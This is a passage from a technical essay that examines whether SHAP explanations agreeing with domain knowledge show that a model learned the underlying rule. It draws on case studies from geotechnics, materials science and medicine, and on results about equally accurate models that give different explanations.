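The explanation for weak shaking is less convincing. Hsiao and colleagues point out that 46 per cent of the training sites between 0.37 and 0.375 g had spread, but the overall rate was only slightly lower, at 42 per cent. The same calculation gives about +0.21, far short of the contribution of +1.29, most of which must therefore come from combinations with other features.

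Elevation is the combination they examined most closely:

| Peak ground acceleration | Elevation | Training sites that spread |
|---|---|---:|
| 0.43–0.47 g | Below 3 m | 44% |
| 0.43–0.47 g | Above 3 m | 77% |
| 0.47–0.50 g | Below 4 m | 58% |
| 0.47–0.50 g | Above 4 m | 16% |

On lower ground, spreading was more common in the more strongly shaken band, as the domain rule suggests, although the two elevation limits differ slightly. On higher ground, the rate of spreading fell from 77 per cent in the weaker band to 16 per cent in the stronger one. Hsiao and colleagues explain that the high sites in the stronger band are also further from the river, where spreading is less likely.

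That can't be the whole explanation, because elevation and distance to the river are features of the model. The model could have used them to account for the safe sites and still learned that shaking raises the risk. But the data come from a single earthquake, so each site has only one level of shaking, and any comparison between levels of shaking is also a comparison between places. When a tree splits the sites at 0.52 g, it may be separating one part of the city from another.

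Soil is an obvious candidate for the missing variable, so Hsiao and colleagues trained a second model with four more features from cone penetration tests, in which a rig pushes an instrumented cone into the ground. The features summarise soil type and strength over the four metres below the water table. Shaking remained the most influential feature, although its mean absolute SHAP value fell from 0.84 to 0.68, and its direction was still counterintuitive. Accuracy on the test sites fell slightly, from 84.2 to 82.8 per cent. If a missing soil property explains the reversal, these four features don't capture it.

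Krishna Kumar, a co-author of the study, later attributed the reversal to sparse data. But Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, also reports that accuracy in a similar model fell from 82.5 to 69.3 per cent when a monotone constraint stopped the predicted risk from falling as shaking rose. A mistake confined to a few sparsely sampled conditions would not account for a drop of 13 percentage points, so the reversed pattern evidently carried information about many sites in this sample.

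### What counted as lateral spreading

A site in the Christchurch data counts as "yes" for spreading if remote sensing showed that it moved more than 0.3 metres, because smaller movements were statistically indistinguishable from no movement. One site that moved 0.259 metres therefore counts as "no", but the model gave it a 76.6 per cent probability of spreading. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the label is ambiguous and that the model's reasoning is sound.

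The distance calculation left out the Shirley stream, so the distance feature can be too large for sites near it. One such site, 2.1 kilometres from the Avon River, moved 0.388 metres, but the model gave it only a 15.9 per cent chance of spreading, mostly because distance contributed −1.6. In that part of the city, the model detected only a quarter of the test sites that had spread. In the summary plot, a site with this error is a red dot on the left of the distance row. This is where the domain rule implies a distant site should be, so the measurement error looks like agreement with the rule.

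The labels are in doubt for a whole group of sites. Where shaking was between 0.43 and 0.47 g, 77 per cent of the higher sites were labelled from images as having spread, and shaking has positive SHAP values. Records in the New Zealand Geotechnical Database, which rely on visible cracks, describe the same area as having "minor liquefaction with no apparent lateral movement". If the ground records are right, the positive SHAP values come from the way movement was measured rather than from the earthquake.

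The study's abstract reports that the model identified the importance of soil characteristics, "validating its alignment with domain understanding", but doesn't mention the shaking result. The conclusion is more open and describes "incorrect learning patterns", especially for shaking.

Even the agreement on soil depends on the sample. The most accurate of the three models, at 85.5 per cent, uses soil type but not soil strength. It lowers the predicted risk for very sandy soil, by 1.8 in log-odds at one site, although loose sand liquefies easily. In the Christchurch data, the sandiest sites also tend to have dense, strong soil, so the model can infer strength from type. Hsiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned the underlying physics, but they warn that it may not work at sites without the same correlation. In another city, it could lower the predicted risk for loose,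 clean sand, which is some of the most dangerous ground.

### A feature that partly stood for platinum

In the Christchurch study, a row that looked wrong prompted further investigation. But even when a feature looks plausible, much of its effect can come from the make-up of the dataset. Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) found this for spin Hall conductivity in *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*. Spin Hall conductivity measures how strongly an electric current through a material produces a sideways flow of electron spin, which is useful in some kinds of electronics. Physicists can calculate it from quantum mechanics with density functional theory (DFT), but this takes about a thousand processor-hours per compound.

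Mahshook and Banerjee trained a random forest to predict a compound's DFT value from its chemical formula. Their data were published values for 7,513 compositions, each described by 211 features. The average error on held-out compounds was 114.5 units, slightly lower than the 118.7 and 126.7 reported for two neural networks that also use the crystal structure. More than half of the compounds have values below 200, and a few exceed 2,000.

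One of the most influential features was the share of a compound's outer electrons in p orbitals. This makes physical sense, because the effect depends partly on how p and d orbitals mix. But the SHAP explanations of individual predictions were suspicious, because the feature made large positive contributions in compounds that contain platinum and smaller ones in compounds with other heavy elements. The p-electron features dominated the explanations for three platinum-free training compounds whose conductivity the model underestimated by more than 900 units.

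Platinum compounds make up much of the dataset's high end, so the p-electron share could serve partly as a marker for platinum. To test this, Mahshook and Banerjee shuffled the feature's values among the platinum compounds, which breaks its link with platinum. The slope of the predicted response to the p-electron share fell from 3.7 to 0.53 on the transformed scale used for training. Shuffling also breaks the feature's links with everything else in those compounds, so the 86 per cent fall does not isolate platinum's part in the effect.

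Two common checks, resampling the training data and changing the algorithm, would have missed the problem because both leave the dataset's composition unchanged. The p-electron share was among the top features in all 20 resamplings, and a second model, a Gaussian process, showed the same dependence on platinum.

Mahshook and Banerjee then ran new DFT calculations. The values below are in the units of the original labels, (ħ/e)(S/cm):

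| Compound | Contains platinum | Model's prediction | New calculation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VPt₈ | Yes | 1,452 | 1,393 |
| BiPt | Yes | 814 | 1,229 |
| LiIr | No | 1,141 | 1,826 |
| HgOsPb₂ | No | 717 | 2,703 |
| HfC | No | 695 | 120 |
| K₂Pb₂O₃ | No | 11 | 85 |

The calculated value for the platinum-free compound HgOsPb₂ was almost four times the model's prediction. The paper presents this as confirmation that the model undervalues strong compounds without platinum. The calculation shows that the prediction was badly wrong, but not that the link with platinum caused the error. BiPt contains platinum, and its calculated value is 51 per cent above the prediction, not far from the 60 per cent for platinum-free LiIr. (The paper counts BiPt as a success by a narrower measure, which gives 883.) A random forest averages the outcomes of training compounds, so it tends to underestimate very high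 values whatever the compound contains.

A test on the held-out compounds also suggests that the consequences are modest. Mahshook and Banerjee raised the scores of platinum-free compounds with heavy elements by 20 per cent and reranked all the compounds. Of the 25 compounds with true values of at least 1,000, the top 150 then included 19, up from 17. With a threshold of 500, the adjustment often made the ranking worse. They present the adjustment as a test of the diagnosis, not as a correction for others to use.

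The row for HfC (hafnium carbide) concerns the training data rather than the model. The label was 3.62, but the new calculation gave 120, about thirty times as much. Mahshook and Banerjee noticed the case because the model's prediction was nearly 200 times the label, which anyone could find without SHAP. Either the prediction or the label could have been wrong, and the calculation suggested that both were. They call the label a "probable" error. Some caution is reasonable, since published calculations for another compound in the study, W₃Ta, range from 1,011 to 2,250.

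They warn that every model trained on these data inherits the error. Their own forest evidently did not reproduce it, since it predicted 695 for a compound labelled 3.62. A single bad label among thousands has little effect on a model that averages many cases, and even less on a summary plot. Errors that affect a whole group of similar cases, as the disputed labels in Christchurch may have, are more dangerous because the model can learn them as a pattern.

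SHAP was useful in this audit because it prompted the question about platinum. The answers came from altering the data and from physics calculations that used neither the model nor its training labels. Mahshook and Banerjee say that SHAP identifies statistical correlates in the training data and can't establish what physically determines the conductivity.

### Rows that look right for an incidental reason

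A simulation makes it possible to compare SHAP plots with true effects. In an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, invented 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They trained an XGBoost model on eight features. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew what each feature really did:

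| Feature | Direction in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the economy | Raises | Raises |
| Advertising spending | Raises | None |
| Discount | Lowers | Raises slightly |
| Bugs reported | Raises | None |

The features did not include how much each customer needed the product. Customers who need it more report more bugs and renew more often, and sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Two rows therefore look absurd to anyone with business experience.

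The same person would accept the rows for the economy and advertising, but would be wrong about advertising. Spending on advertising follows how much customers use the product and how recently it had an upgrade, both of which do affect renewal. The training method favours simple models, so it used advertising as a summary of the two. Dillon and colleagues remark that nothing about this result seems intuitively wrong, so a company might have acted on it and discovered the mistake only after spending the money. The row for the economy is trustworthy because the economy is independent of everything else in the simulation, measured or not, but the plot doesn't show that independence.

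Double machine learning, a causal method, correctly found no evidence that advertising affects renewal. It predicts both advertising and renewal from the other features, then tests whether the prediction errors are related. For discounts, the same method wrongly estimated a large negative effect because it can't adjust for a need that nobody recorded.

Abrams' law is well established, so the water-cement ratio does affect concrete's strength, but the slope in a SHAP plot may not come from that effect alone. If laboratories that use less water also prepare and cure their samples more carefully, part of the slope reflects that care. The plot would still match the textbook, but the model would overstate how much strength a less careful builder could gain by using less water.

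In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) looked for this kind of incidental signal in five materials datasets from published papers. Research groups specialise and methods improve, so a compound's make-up may reveal who reported it and when. For each dataset, Jablonka trained one model to predict the author, journal and year from chemical features, and another to predict the material's property from those predictions alone. If the second model does as well as an ordinary one, good accuracy does not prove that a model has learned chemistry.

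In most of the datasets, the guesses had some predictive value. For light-emitting molecules, they predicted the colour of the light better than a simple average did, but less well than chemical features. For battery capacity, they did no better than the average. For solar-cell materials, guessed authorship identified the top 10 per cent with an accuracy of 0.900, against 0.899 for chemical features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because answering "no" every time would also be right about 90 per cent of the time. Jablonka acknowledges that the size of the effect depends on how accuracy is measured.

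In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of 1,815 authors a molecule came from, using only its structure. The true author was among its top five guesses 60 per cent of the time. A second model, given only the target protein and these author probabilities, predicted drug activity about as well as a simple model with access to the structure.

Both studies show that the data would let ordinary models rely on authorship, but neither shows that they do. Suppose a group known for very stable compounds often works with one metal. A SHAP plot might show that this metal raises predicted stability, and a chemist could explain the result by the metal's strong bonds. The plot would look the same if the model were mainly recognising the group's work. Testing the model on compounds from groups that contributed nothing to its training data, as both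 studies recommend, is a better way to distinguish these explanations.

### Asthma and the missing variable

The best-known reversed effect dates from the mid-1990s, about twenty years before SHAP, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than the general population. The researchers decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned other such patterns that they couldn't see.

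In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They used an additive model with a few pairwise interactions, so they could read each feature's effect directly from a graph. The model again showed the asthma effect. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

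These graphs describe the model exactly, whereas some SHAP values are approximations. The asthma graph is still misleading about asthma because the problem comes from the data, so better attribution methods can't fix it.

It is possible to reply that the model made no mistake. Invented numbers show how this can be:

| | Risk of death in intensive care | Risk of death in ordinary care | Share in intensive care | Overall risk |
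|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asthma | 8% | 25% | 90% | 9.7% |
| No asthma | 5% | 12% | 20% | 10.6% |

Asthma raises the risk of death under either kind of care, but patients with asthma are less likely to die overall because most of them get intensive care. A model without information about care should therefore predict a lower risk for them. The reversed effect is a correct conditional association, meaning it holds among patients whose other recorded features are the same.

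*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that the core problem was that the model predicted something different from what its users wanted to know. It criticises Caruana and colleagues for changing the asthma term by hand instead of pointing this out. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) explains that the labels recorded who died under the care they actually received, but the hospitals needed to know who would die if everyone received the same care.

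The difference matters as soon as someone acts on the prediction. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes such predictions as risks "under current care" and warns that asthma patients sent home because of a low predicted risk would probably do worse than predicted. Caruana (2022) says in lecture slides that the model is good for health insurers, who need to know what patients will cost under current practice, but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

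The reply is a persuasive defence of the predictions, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the domain rule. "Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous" is a rule about patients who get the same care, and the model has learned something else. Similarly, the Christchurch model may be useful for estimating which other properties in the city moved in 2011, but it is a poor guide to what a stronger earthquake would do.

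The reply also needs evidence in each case, because a missing variable can always be proposed to explain an unwelcome result. In the pneumonia study, doctors could identify the variable. In the study of alkali-activated slag, the contribution of coarse aggregate changed sign once the model included specimen size and other features. In Christchurch, adding soil measurements did not change the direction of shaking's contribution, so a missing variable is still a guess there.

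A missing variable can make a row of a SHAP plot match a domain rule, just as it can make a row reverse one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, no standard attribution method measures causal effects in the world without strong additional assumptions, and a causal reading requires a separate causal model. In Khan and colleagues' solar power example, a large SHAP value for temperature shows that the forecast relies on temperature, not that temperature changes the plant's output. Similarly, if an unmeasured property of the ground explains the reversed row for shaking in Christchurch, it may also have helped produce the matching row for groundwater.

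## Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even good data may not determine which way a model responds to a feature. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, and which one training produces depends on the algorithm, its settings, the available inputs and the random numbers used. Researchers call this underspecification. It bears on the fourth premise, which concerns how the plotted model compares with others that the same data could have produced. If equally accurate models respond to a feature in opposite directions, a match with a domain rule in one of them may be an accident of which model someone trained.

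### Opposite directions at nearly the same accuracy

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. The outcome is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. Three linear models predict it almost equally well, but their interventional summary plots differ:

| Model | R² | Row for x₁ | Row for x₂ |
|---|---:|---|---|
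| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.80 | Red on the right | Red on the right |
| 1.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ | 0.79 | Red on the right | Red on the left |
| −0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂ | 0.79 | Red on the left | Red on the right |

When both features equal 1, all three models predict 1. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, they predict 0, 1.2 and −1.2. Such a case is ten standard deviations from typical data, so no ordinary test set would contain one, and the models that get it wrong would not score worse.

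It is possible to work out how much accuracy a reversal costs. If βᵢ is a feature's coefficient in the best model and ρ is the correlation between the two features, a model with the opposite sign exists as soon as one accepts an increase in mean squared error of more than

βᵢ² × (1 − ρ²)

In the example, this is about 0.01, or less than 1 per cent of the outcome's variance. If the features were independent, it would be 0.25, a third of the outcome's variance. Directions are therefore most at risk for features that have weak effects or near-duplicates.

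These differences between plots reflect differences in the models' predictions, not errors in SHAP. Exact interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's predictions and the background data, so two models that give the same prediction for every input have the same plot. But according to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), methods that estimate SHAP values by sampling can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction by the same model, even when the model is confident. A researcher should therefore repeat the SHAP calculation on one model before attributing a difference between plots to the models.

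### Reinforced-concrete walls

In *Beyond development*, Zaker Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in engineering. They used laboratory tests of 164 reinforced-concrete walls to predict drift capacity, which is how far a wall can lean, as a percentage of its height, before it loses much of its strength. They trained their models on 70 per cent of the walls and tested them on the rest, about 49.

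Two of their models were random forests with four inputs each, including the wall's slenderness. The first forest's other inputs described the spacing of the steel and the size of the reinforced edge zones. The second forest's were the vertical load, a strength ratio for the steel, and the amount of transverse steel in the edge zones relative to the amount required. Both forests had a typical error of 0.25 on the training walls and 0.43 on the test walls. SHAP ranked slenderness first in both, but the other important features differed.

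Part of that difference was unavoidable, because a SHAP plot can't include an input the model wasn't given. Still, readers who saw only one plot would have formed different lists of what matters in a wall depending on which plot they saw, and they couldn't have used the test error to choose between the lists.

The comparison between algorithms is more relevant to domain rules. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues also trained support vector machines, which here fit a smooth surface through the data. Some features, including slenderness, affected predicted drift in the same direction in both the support vector machines and the random forests. But predicted drift rose with the ratio of provided to required transverse steel in a support vector machine, while it fell at larger ratios in the second random forest.

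Transverse steel holds the concrete at the wall's edges together, so an engineer might expect more of it to let the wall lean further. By that standard, the support vector machine passes the visual check and the forest fails. But Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues think that probably only slenderness and shear stress, of the database's features, truly explain drift. If they are right, the support vector machine matches the engineer's expectation by coincidence. They describe models of the same type as equally accurate but don't say this of the support vector machine and the forest, so the two models' opposite results may partly reflect a difference in quality.

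Another forest, which used only slenderness and shear stress, the two features in an established formula for drift, had a lower test error of 0.36. In this case, test error could therefore be used to identify a better model, but not to choose between the two forests that left out shear stress.

A harder test can sometimes separate models that an ordinary one can't. The same paper uses 3,512 computer simulations of the shear strength of slotted steel channels, in which sheet thickness and slot length occur in only nine combinations. In ordinary cross-validation, every combination appears in both the training and the test data. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues also ran a version that held out whole combinations:

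| Model | Error, random groups | Error, whole combinations held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tuned random forest | 5,591 | 37,320 |
| Standard random forest | 11,927 | 27,240 |
| Linear model of log strength, using thickness, slot length and their product | 20,356 | 24,106 |

The order of the three models reversed. The forests had scored well on the ordinary test because they predicted accurately near combinations in their training data. A SHAP plot of the tuned forest would have described the model that predicted worst on new combinations.

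### The ranking impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that some disagreement between explanations is unavoidable. Their theorem is about ranking features by an importance score that is never negative, such as the mean absolute SHAP value. It concerns three properties that one might want a ranking to have:

- **Faithful:** if feature j has a higher score than feature k in a model, the ranking puts j above k.
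- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

Suppose training can produce one model in which j scores higher than k, and another in which k scores higher than j. A complete ranking must place one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order contradicts the scores in one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. A ranking therefore cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. Caraker and colleagues also checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

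Caraker and colleagues show that equally accurate models with different explanations exist when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two inputs of any model then gives another model with the same expected error but with the two features' attribution scores exchanged. In gradient boosting, the first tree picks one of two similar features by chance. Splits on that feature capture most of the information the two share, so later trees gain less from splitting on the other. An idealised formula predicts that, at a correlation of 0.9, the first feature will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the other. In the paper's simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

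Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a standard breast-cancer dataset, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48 per cent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so in only 2 per cent. In data on 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable, not even one with a correlation of 0.86.

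To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10 per cent of the models put the two features in the opposite order from the rest. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The figure was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more.

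A dataset counts towards the 68 per cent if it has just one unstable pair of features, and a dataset with many features has many pairs. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models will often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But chance can also make the figure too high. By their calculation, a pair whose true rate is 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. With 20 such pairs, if they behaved independently, the chance that at least one would cross it is 79 per cent.

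Noise in the SHAP calculation accounts for little of the instability. In the breast-cancer data, 11 per cent of the feature pairs were unstable across 20 explanations of one neural network with different background samples, while 87 per cent were unstable across 20 trained networks. Fixing the random seed only hides the problem. With XGBoost's random sampling switched off, 50 retrainings on the same data gave identical rankings, but training on 50 different subsets of the rows made 45 pairs unstable.

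### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. It reports a tie between two features if the average difference in their scores is less than 1.96 standard errors.

Ranking two features of similar importance consistently can take far more than 25 models. For the two measures of cell size, the order still changed 30 per cent of the time between averages of 25 models. It never changed between averages of 50, but only 50 models were available, so every average included the same models. By the paper's formula, this pair needs about 120.

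When two features tie, this kind of training doesn't tend to produce models that rely more on one than the other. But the single model an engineer is going to use may still rely heavily on one of them.

The theorem also does not show how often directions change, because its scores have no sign. The same proof would work for directions, since no single reported direction can be faithful to two equally good models that respond to a feature in opposite ways. But interchangeable features guarantee only that the ranking can change. For example, swapping the inputs of 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ gives 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, which reverses the ranking but leaves both directions positive. Reversing a direction requires the larger departure, calculated earlier, from the best model. The 68 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a retrained model would contradict a domain rule, which the survey did not measure.

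The proposed averaging would not reveal such a contradiction either. Averaging the absolute scores of 1.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ and −0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂ makes both features look important, with equal scores, and hides the fact that each model reverses the direction of one feature. To check a direction across models, a researcher has to compare the signed responses.

### What agreement across models can show

In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed studying a whole class of models at once instead of a single fitted one. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to SHAP values in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They consider all models of a given type whose average error is below a chosen limit, which they call the Rashomon set. They report the sign of a feature's SHAP value, or the ranking of two features, only if every model in the set agrees on it.

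They do not settle for a majority because most models can agree on a ranking that has no basis in the formula behind the data. This happened in a simulation where they trained five neural networks on data in which two features had interchangeable roles. For the case they examined, four of the networks ranked the second feature above the first. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate of the five. All five agreed on the signs of the three features that mattered but not on the sign of the one that had no effect.

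Their house-price example shows the same problem for an effect whose direction anyone could check. They predicted the prices of 1,446 houses from 15 features with an additive model, whose SHAP values contain no hidden interactions, after removing strongly correlated features. They accepted models with an error up to 200 dollars above the best model's, for houses worth between about 50,000 and 500,000 dollars. For the cheapest house, which has no garage, the plotted contribution of the missing garage is clearly negative, as expected, but the accepted models give it different signs. A researcher who had plotted only one model would have reported a match that other, almost equally accurate models don't support.

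If the error limit is too loose, the models agree on almost nothing. Even the 200 dollars that Laberge and colleagues consider negligible allowed predictions for this one house to range from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars.

Models that disagree about single features may still agree about a combination, so the data can support a rule about two features together even when they can't support one about either alone. In the example with a correlation of 0.98, a limit just loose enough to admit all three models leaves the direction of each feature's effect undecided. But every model within that limit predicts that raising both features by one unit raises the outcome by between 0.88 and 1.12.

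For linear and additive models, researchers can search the whole set of equally accurate models exactly. For most other types, they have to train many models and keep the accurate ones, which may miss models with different explanations. Retraining one algorithm with new seeds explores an especially small part of the set. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of classifiers that gave the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two classifiers' SHAP values was below 0.5. SHAP values were usually similar between models of the same type, but often differed between tree-based and linear models.

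That study counts two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same yes-or-no answers, even if the scores behind those answers differ. It also measures the order of features and doesn't report changes of direction separately. Despite these limitations, its practical lesson holds: agreement among ten boosted-tree models is weaker evidence than agreement among a boosted-tree model, a neural network and a Gaussian process.

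If a varied set of accurate models all show the same direction, the match is unlikely to be due to the choice of algorithm or seed. The data and any assumptions the models share determine the direction. This agreement is not evidence that the direction is right, because models trained on the same flawed data can share an error, as the two models that both depended on platinum did. A missing variable shifts the slope in every accurate model, so training more of them doesn't correct the error.

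In Christchurch, looking for agreement among models might even have led researchers to reject the correct rule. The model forced to follow the rule about shaking was 13 percentage points less accurate, so allowing an accuracy gap of only a few points would have excluded it and kept the models in which stronger shaking lowers the risk.

Disagreement between models doesn't refute a rule, either. In the example with three linear models, both features really raise the outcome, and the models disagree only because the data can't separate the two effects.

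### Explanations that contradict physics

*A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (Naser, 2025) describes conflicting explanations as one of three paradoxes engineers face when they adopt machine learning. The other two are accurate formulas that offer no physical understanding and optimal designs that are hard to build, such as a steel tube with a non-standard diameter.

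Naser's example of conflicting explanations uses a random forest trained on about 140 tests to predict how long reinforced-concrete columns withstand fire. Its R² on held-out columns was 0.75. Naser explained its predictions with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one case, and looked for columns where the two disagreed. For one column, they gave some features opposite signs. Naser calls this a Rashomon paradox, but the conflict comes from the explanation methods, since there is only one model.

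Naser also reports that some attributions contradict physics despite the model's accuracy. In one, an off-centre load reduces a column's fire resistance, which Naser calls "unrealistic". Earlier in the paper, however, Naser finds the same effect in another column and says it agrees with the mechanics of fire resistance. The earlier verdict is more plausible, since an off-centre load bends a column as well as compressing it. The inconsistency shows how easily someone checking plots by eye can judge the same effect right or wrong when nobody has written down the expected direction beforehand.

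Naser suggests that engineers check attributions against known mechanical behaviour before accepting them. Among equally accurate models, preferring one that behaves as physics requires is reasonable. But choosing a model by its plot has the same drawback as changing the inputs until the plot agrees with theory. If half of the equally accurate models showed the expected direction by chance, training five independently would give a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one that matched.

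## How much a matching plot should raise confidence

A researcher learns little from a matching plot if they would have found one whether or not the model had learned the rule. A match is almost certain if they try several models and keep the one that matches, but it can also be very likely with one model and one plot. The fourth premise, that a model without the rule would probably produce a different plot, is then false. Testing this premise requires measuring how often models that have not learned the rule produce a matching plot.

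### Comparing two probabilities

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of a match:

odds after the match = odds before × (probability of a match if the model has learned the rule / probability of a match if it has not)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, a match is equally likely whether or not the model has learned the rule, so confidence should not change.

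Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 models have learned the rule. If 90 per cent of those models produce a matching plot, as do 80 per cent of the other 100, there are 90 matching plots from models with the rule and 80 from models without it. A match therefore raises the probability that a model has learned the rule from 50 per cent to only 90/170, or 53 per cent. If 90 per cent of models with the rule pass another test, but only 20 per cent of those without it do, passing that test raises the probability to 90/110, or 82 per cent.

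| Confidence before | Test | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | Plot (90% and 80%) | 53% | 33% |
| 50% | Sharper test (90% and 20%) | 82% | 11% |
| 10% | Plot (90% and 80%) | 11% | 5% |
| 10% | Sharper test (90% and 20%) | 33% | 1% |

The first probability is below 100 per cent because a correct model can have a reversed row, as the strain-gauge model did. Starting from 50 per cent confidence, a mismatch on the plot still lowers confidence by 17 points, while a match raises it by only 3. The plot is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a model than for removing them, which is consistent with its record in Christchurch.

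The result also depends on what "learned the rule" means. The figure of 80 per cent is for a directional rule, which has to hold for every input. If "learned the rule" means only that the average trend is right, a model without the rule has the wrong average trend and would seldom show the expected colours. If such a model showed them 10 per cent of the time, the same matching plot would raise confidence from 50 to 90 per cent.

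### Why models without the rule often match

The share of rule-breaking models that still produce a matching plot can easily be as high as 80 per cent. Suppose that, of 100 models that break a directional rule, 80 break it only in a small group of cases and 20 break it broadly. If the row still looks right for 95 per cent of the models with small violations and 20 per cent of those with broad ones, then 76 + 4 = 80 of the models match. The model that reversed the rule for a tenth of its cases and still had a clean row is an example of a small violation.

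Small violations are likely to be more common than broad ones when the training data contain the expected trend. A model that got a strong average trend backwards would usually predict badly, and researchers rarely publish SHAP plots of inaccurate models. In the concrete data Hossain used, strength had a correlation of −0.50 with the water-cement ratio. Someone who knew this, and knew that the model was fairly accurate, could have guessed the colours in the plot's water-cement row. Most of what the plot could show about the average trend was therefore already known, and it shows little about exceptions.

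One way to estimate the second probability is to simulate outcomes for the same mixes from a formula that breaks the rule in a known tenth of cases, train the same kind of model on them, and count how often the plot still matches the rule. If it nearly always does, a match in the real study is weak evidence against violations of that size.

### Why five matching rows are not five confirmations

Papers often list several features whose rows agree with the textbook. If five rows were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, their combined ratio of 1.80 would raise confidence that the model had learned the rules from 50 to 64 per cent. With the sharper test, five independent passes would raise it above 99.9 per cent.

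The rows are not independent, because they describe one model trained on one dataset. If the data contain all five trends, any model that fits the data well will tend to reproduce all five, whether or not it follows each rule for every input. In the extreme case, the rows all match or all fail together, so all five match in 90 per cent of models with the rules and 80 per cent of models without them. The other four matches then add nothing to the first, and confidence stays at 53 per cent.

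Real rows fall somewhere between these extremes. In Christchurch, the rows for the river and the groundwater matched, but the row for shaking did not, so confidence in a model's handling of one feature should not be carried over to another. Readers also need to know how many rows the researcher checked, because five matches out of five are better evidence than five out of twelve.

### Interaction values tested on known formulas

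Researchers rarely know whether a model of a real system has learned the rule, so they can't measure how often a matching plot is misleading. Simulations solve this problem, but they can test two different things: fidelity, which is whether the explanation correctly describes the model, and recovery, which is whether it correctly describes the process that produced the data. An explanation can have complete fidelity even if the model is wrong about the process.

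*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tested both by running each experiment twice. The first run explained the true formula as if it were a trained model, so any error had to come from the explanation method. The second run explained random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on 3,000 noisy examples from the formula, so errors could also come from the trained model.

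There were eight formulas with eight features each. One was purely additive, and the others contained interactions, such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄. The task was to find the pairs of features that interact. Oh compared a new method with two kinds of SHAP interaction values, one of which, called k-SII, works for any model. The scores below are the share of top-ranked pairs that really interact, counting as many pairs as the formula contains:

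| What was explained | What it tests | k-SII | TreeSHAP interaction values |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| True formula | Fidelity | 1.00 | – |
| Random forest | Recovery | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | Recovery | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | Recovery | 0.95 | – |

These results are favourable to SHAP. k-SII ranked the pairs without error on the true formulas and did slightly better than Oh's own method on the trained models. Where the true interaction had a known sign, TreeSHAP's values had the same sign more than 99 per cent of the time. The remaining errors evidently came from the trained models. k-SII found no interactions in the additive formula itself, but it found small ones, up to about 4 per cent of the standard deviation of the output, in the tree models trained on data from that formula.

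Interaction values also detected reversals. In one test, the output was 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂. Raising x₁ increases this output on average, but Oh looked at cases with x₂ above 0.8, where raising x₁ decreases it. Both kinds of interaction value, combined with the feature's own effect, identified every such case. Ordinary SHAP values can miss such reversals, as the 90/10 example showed.

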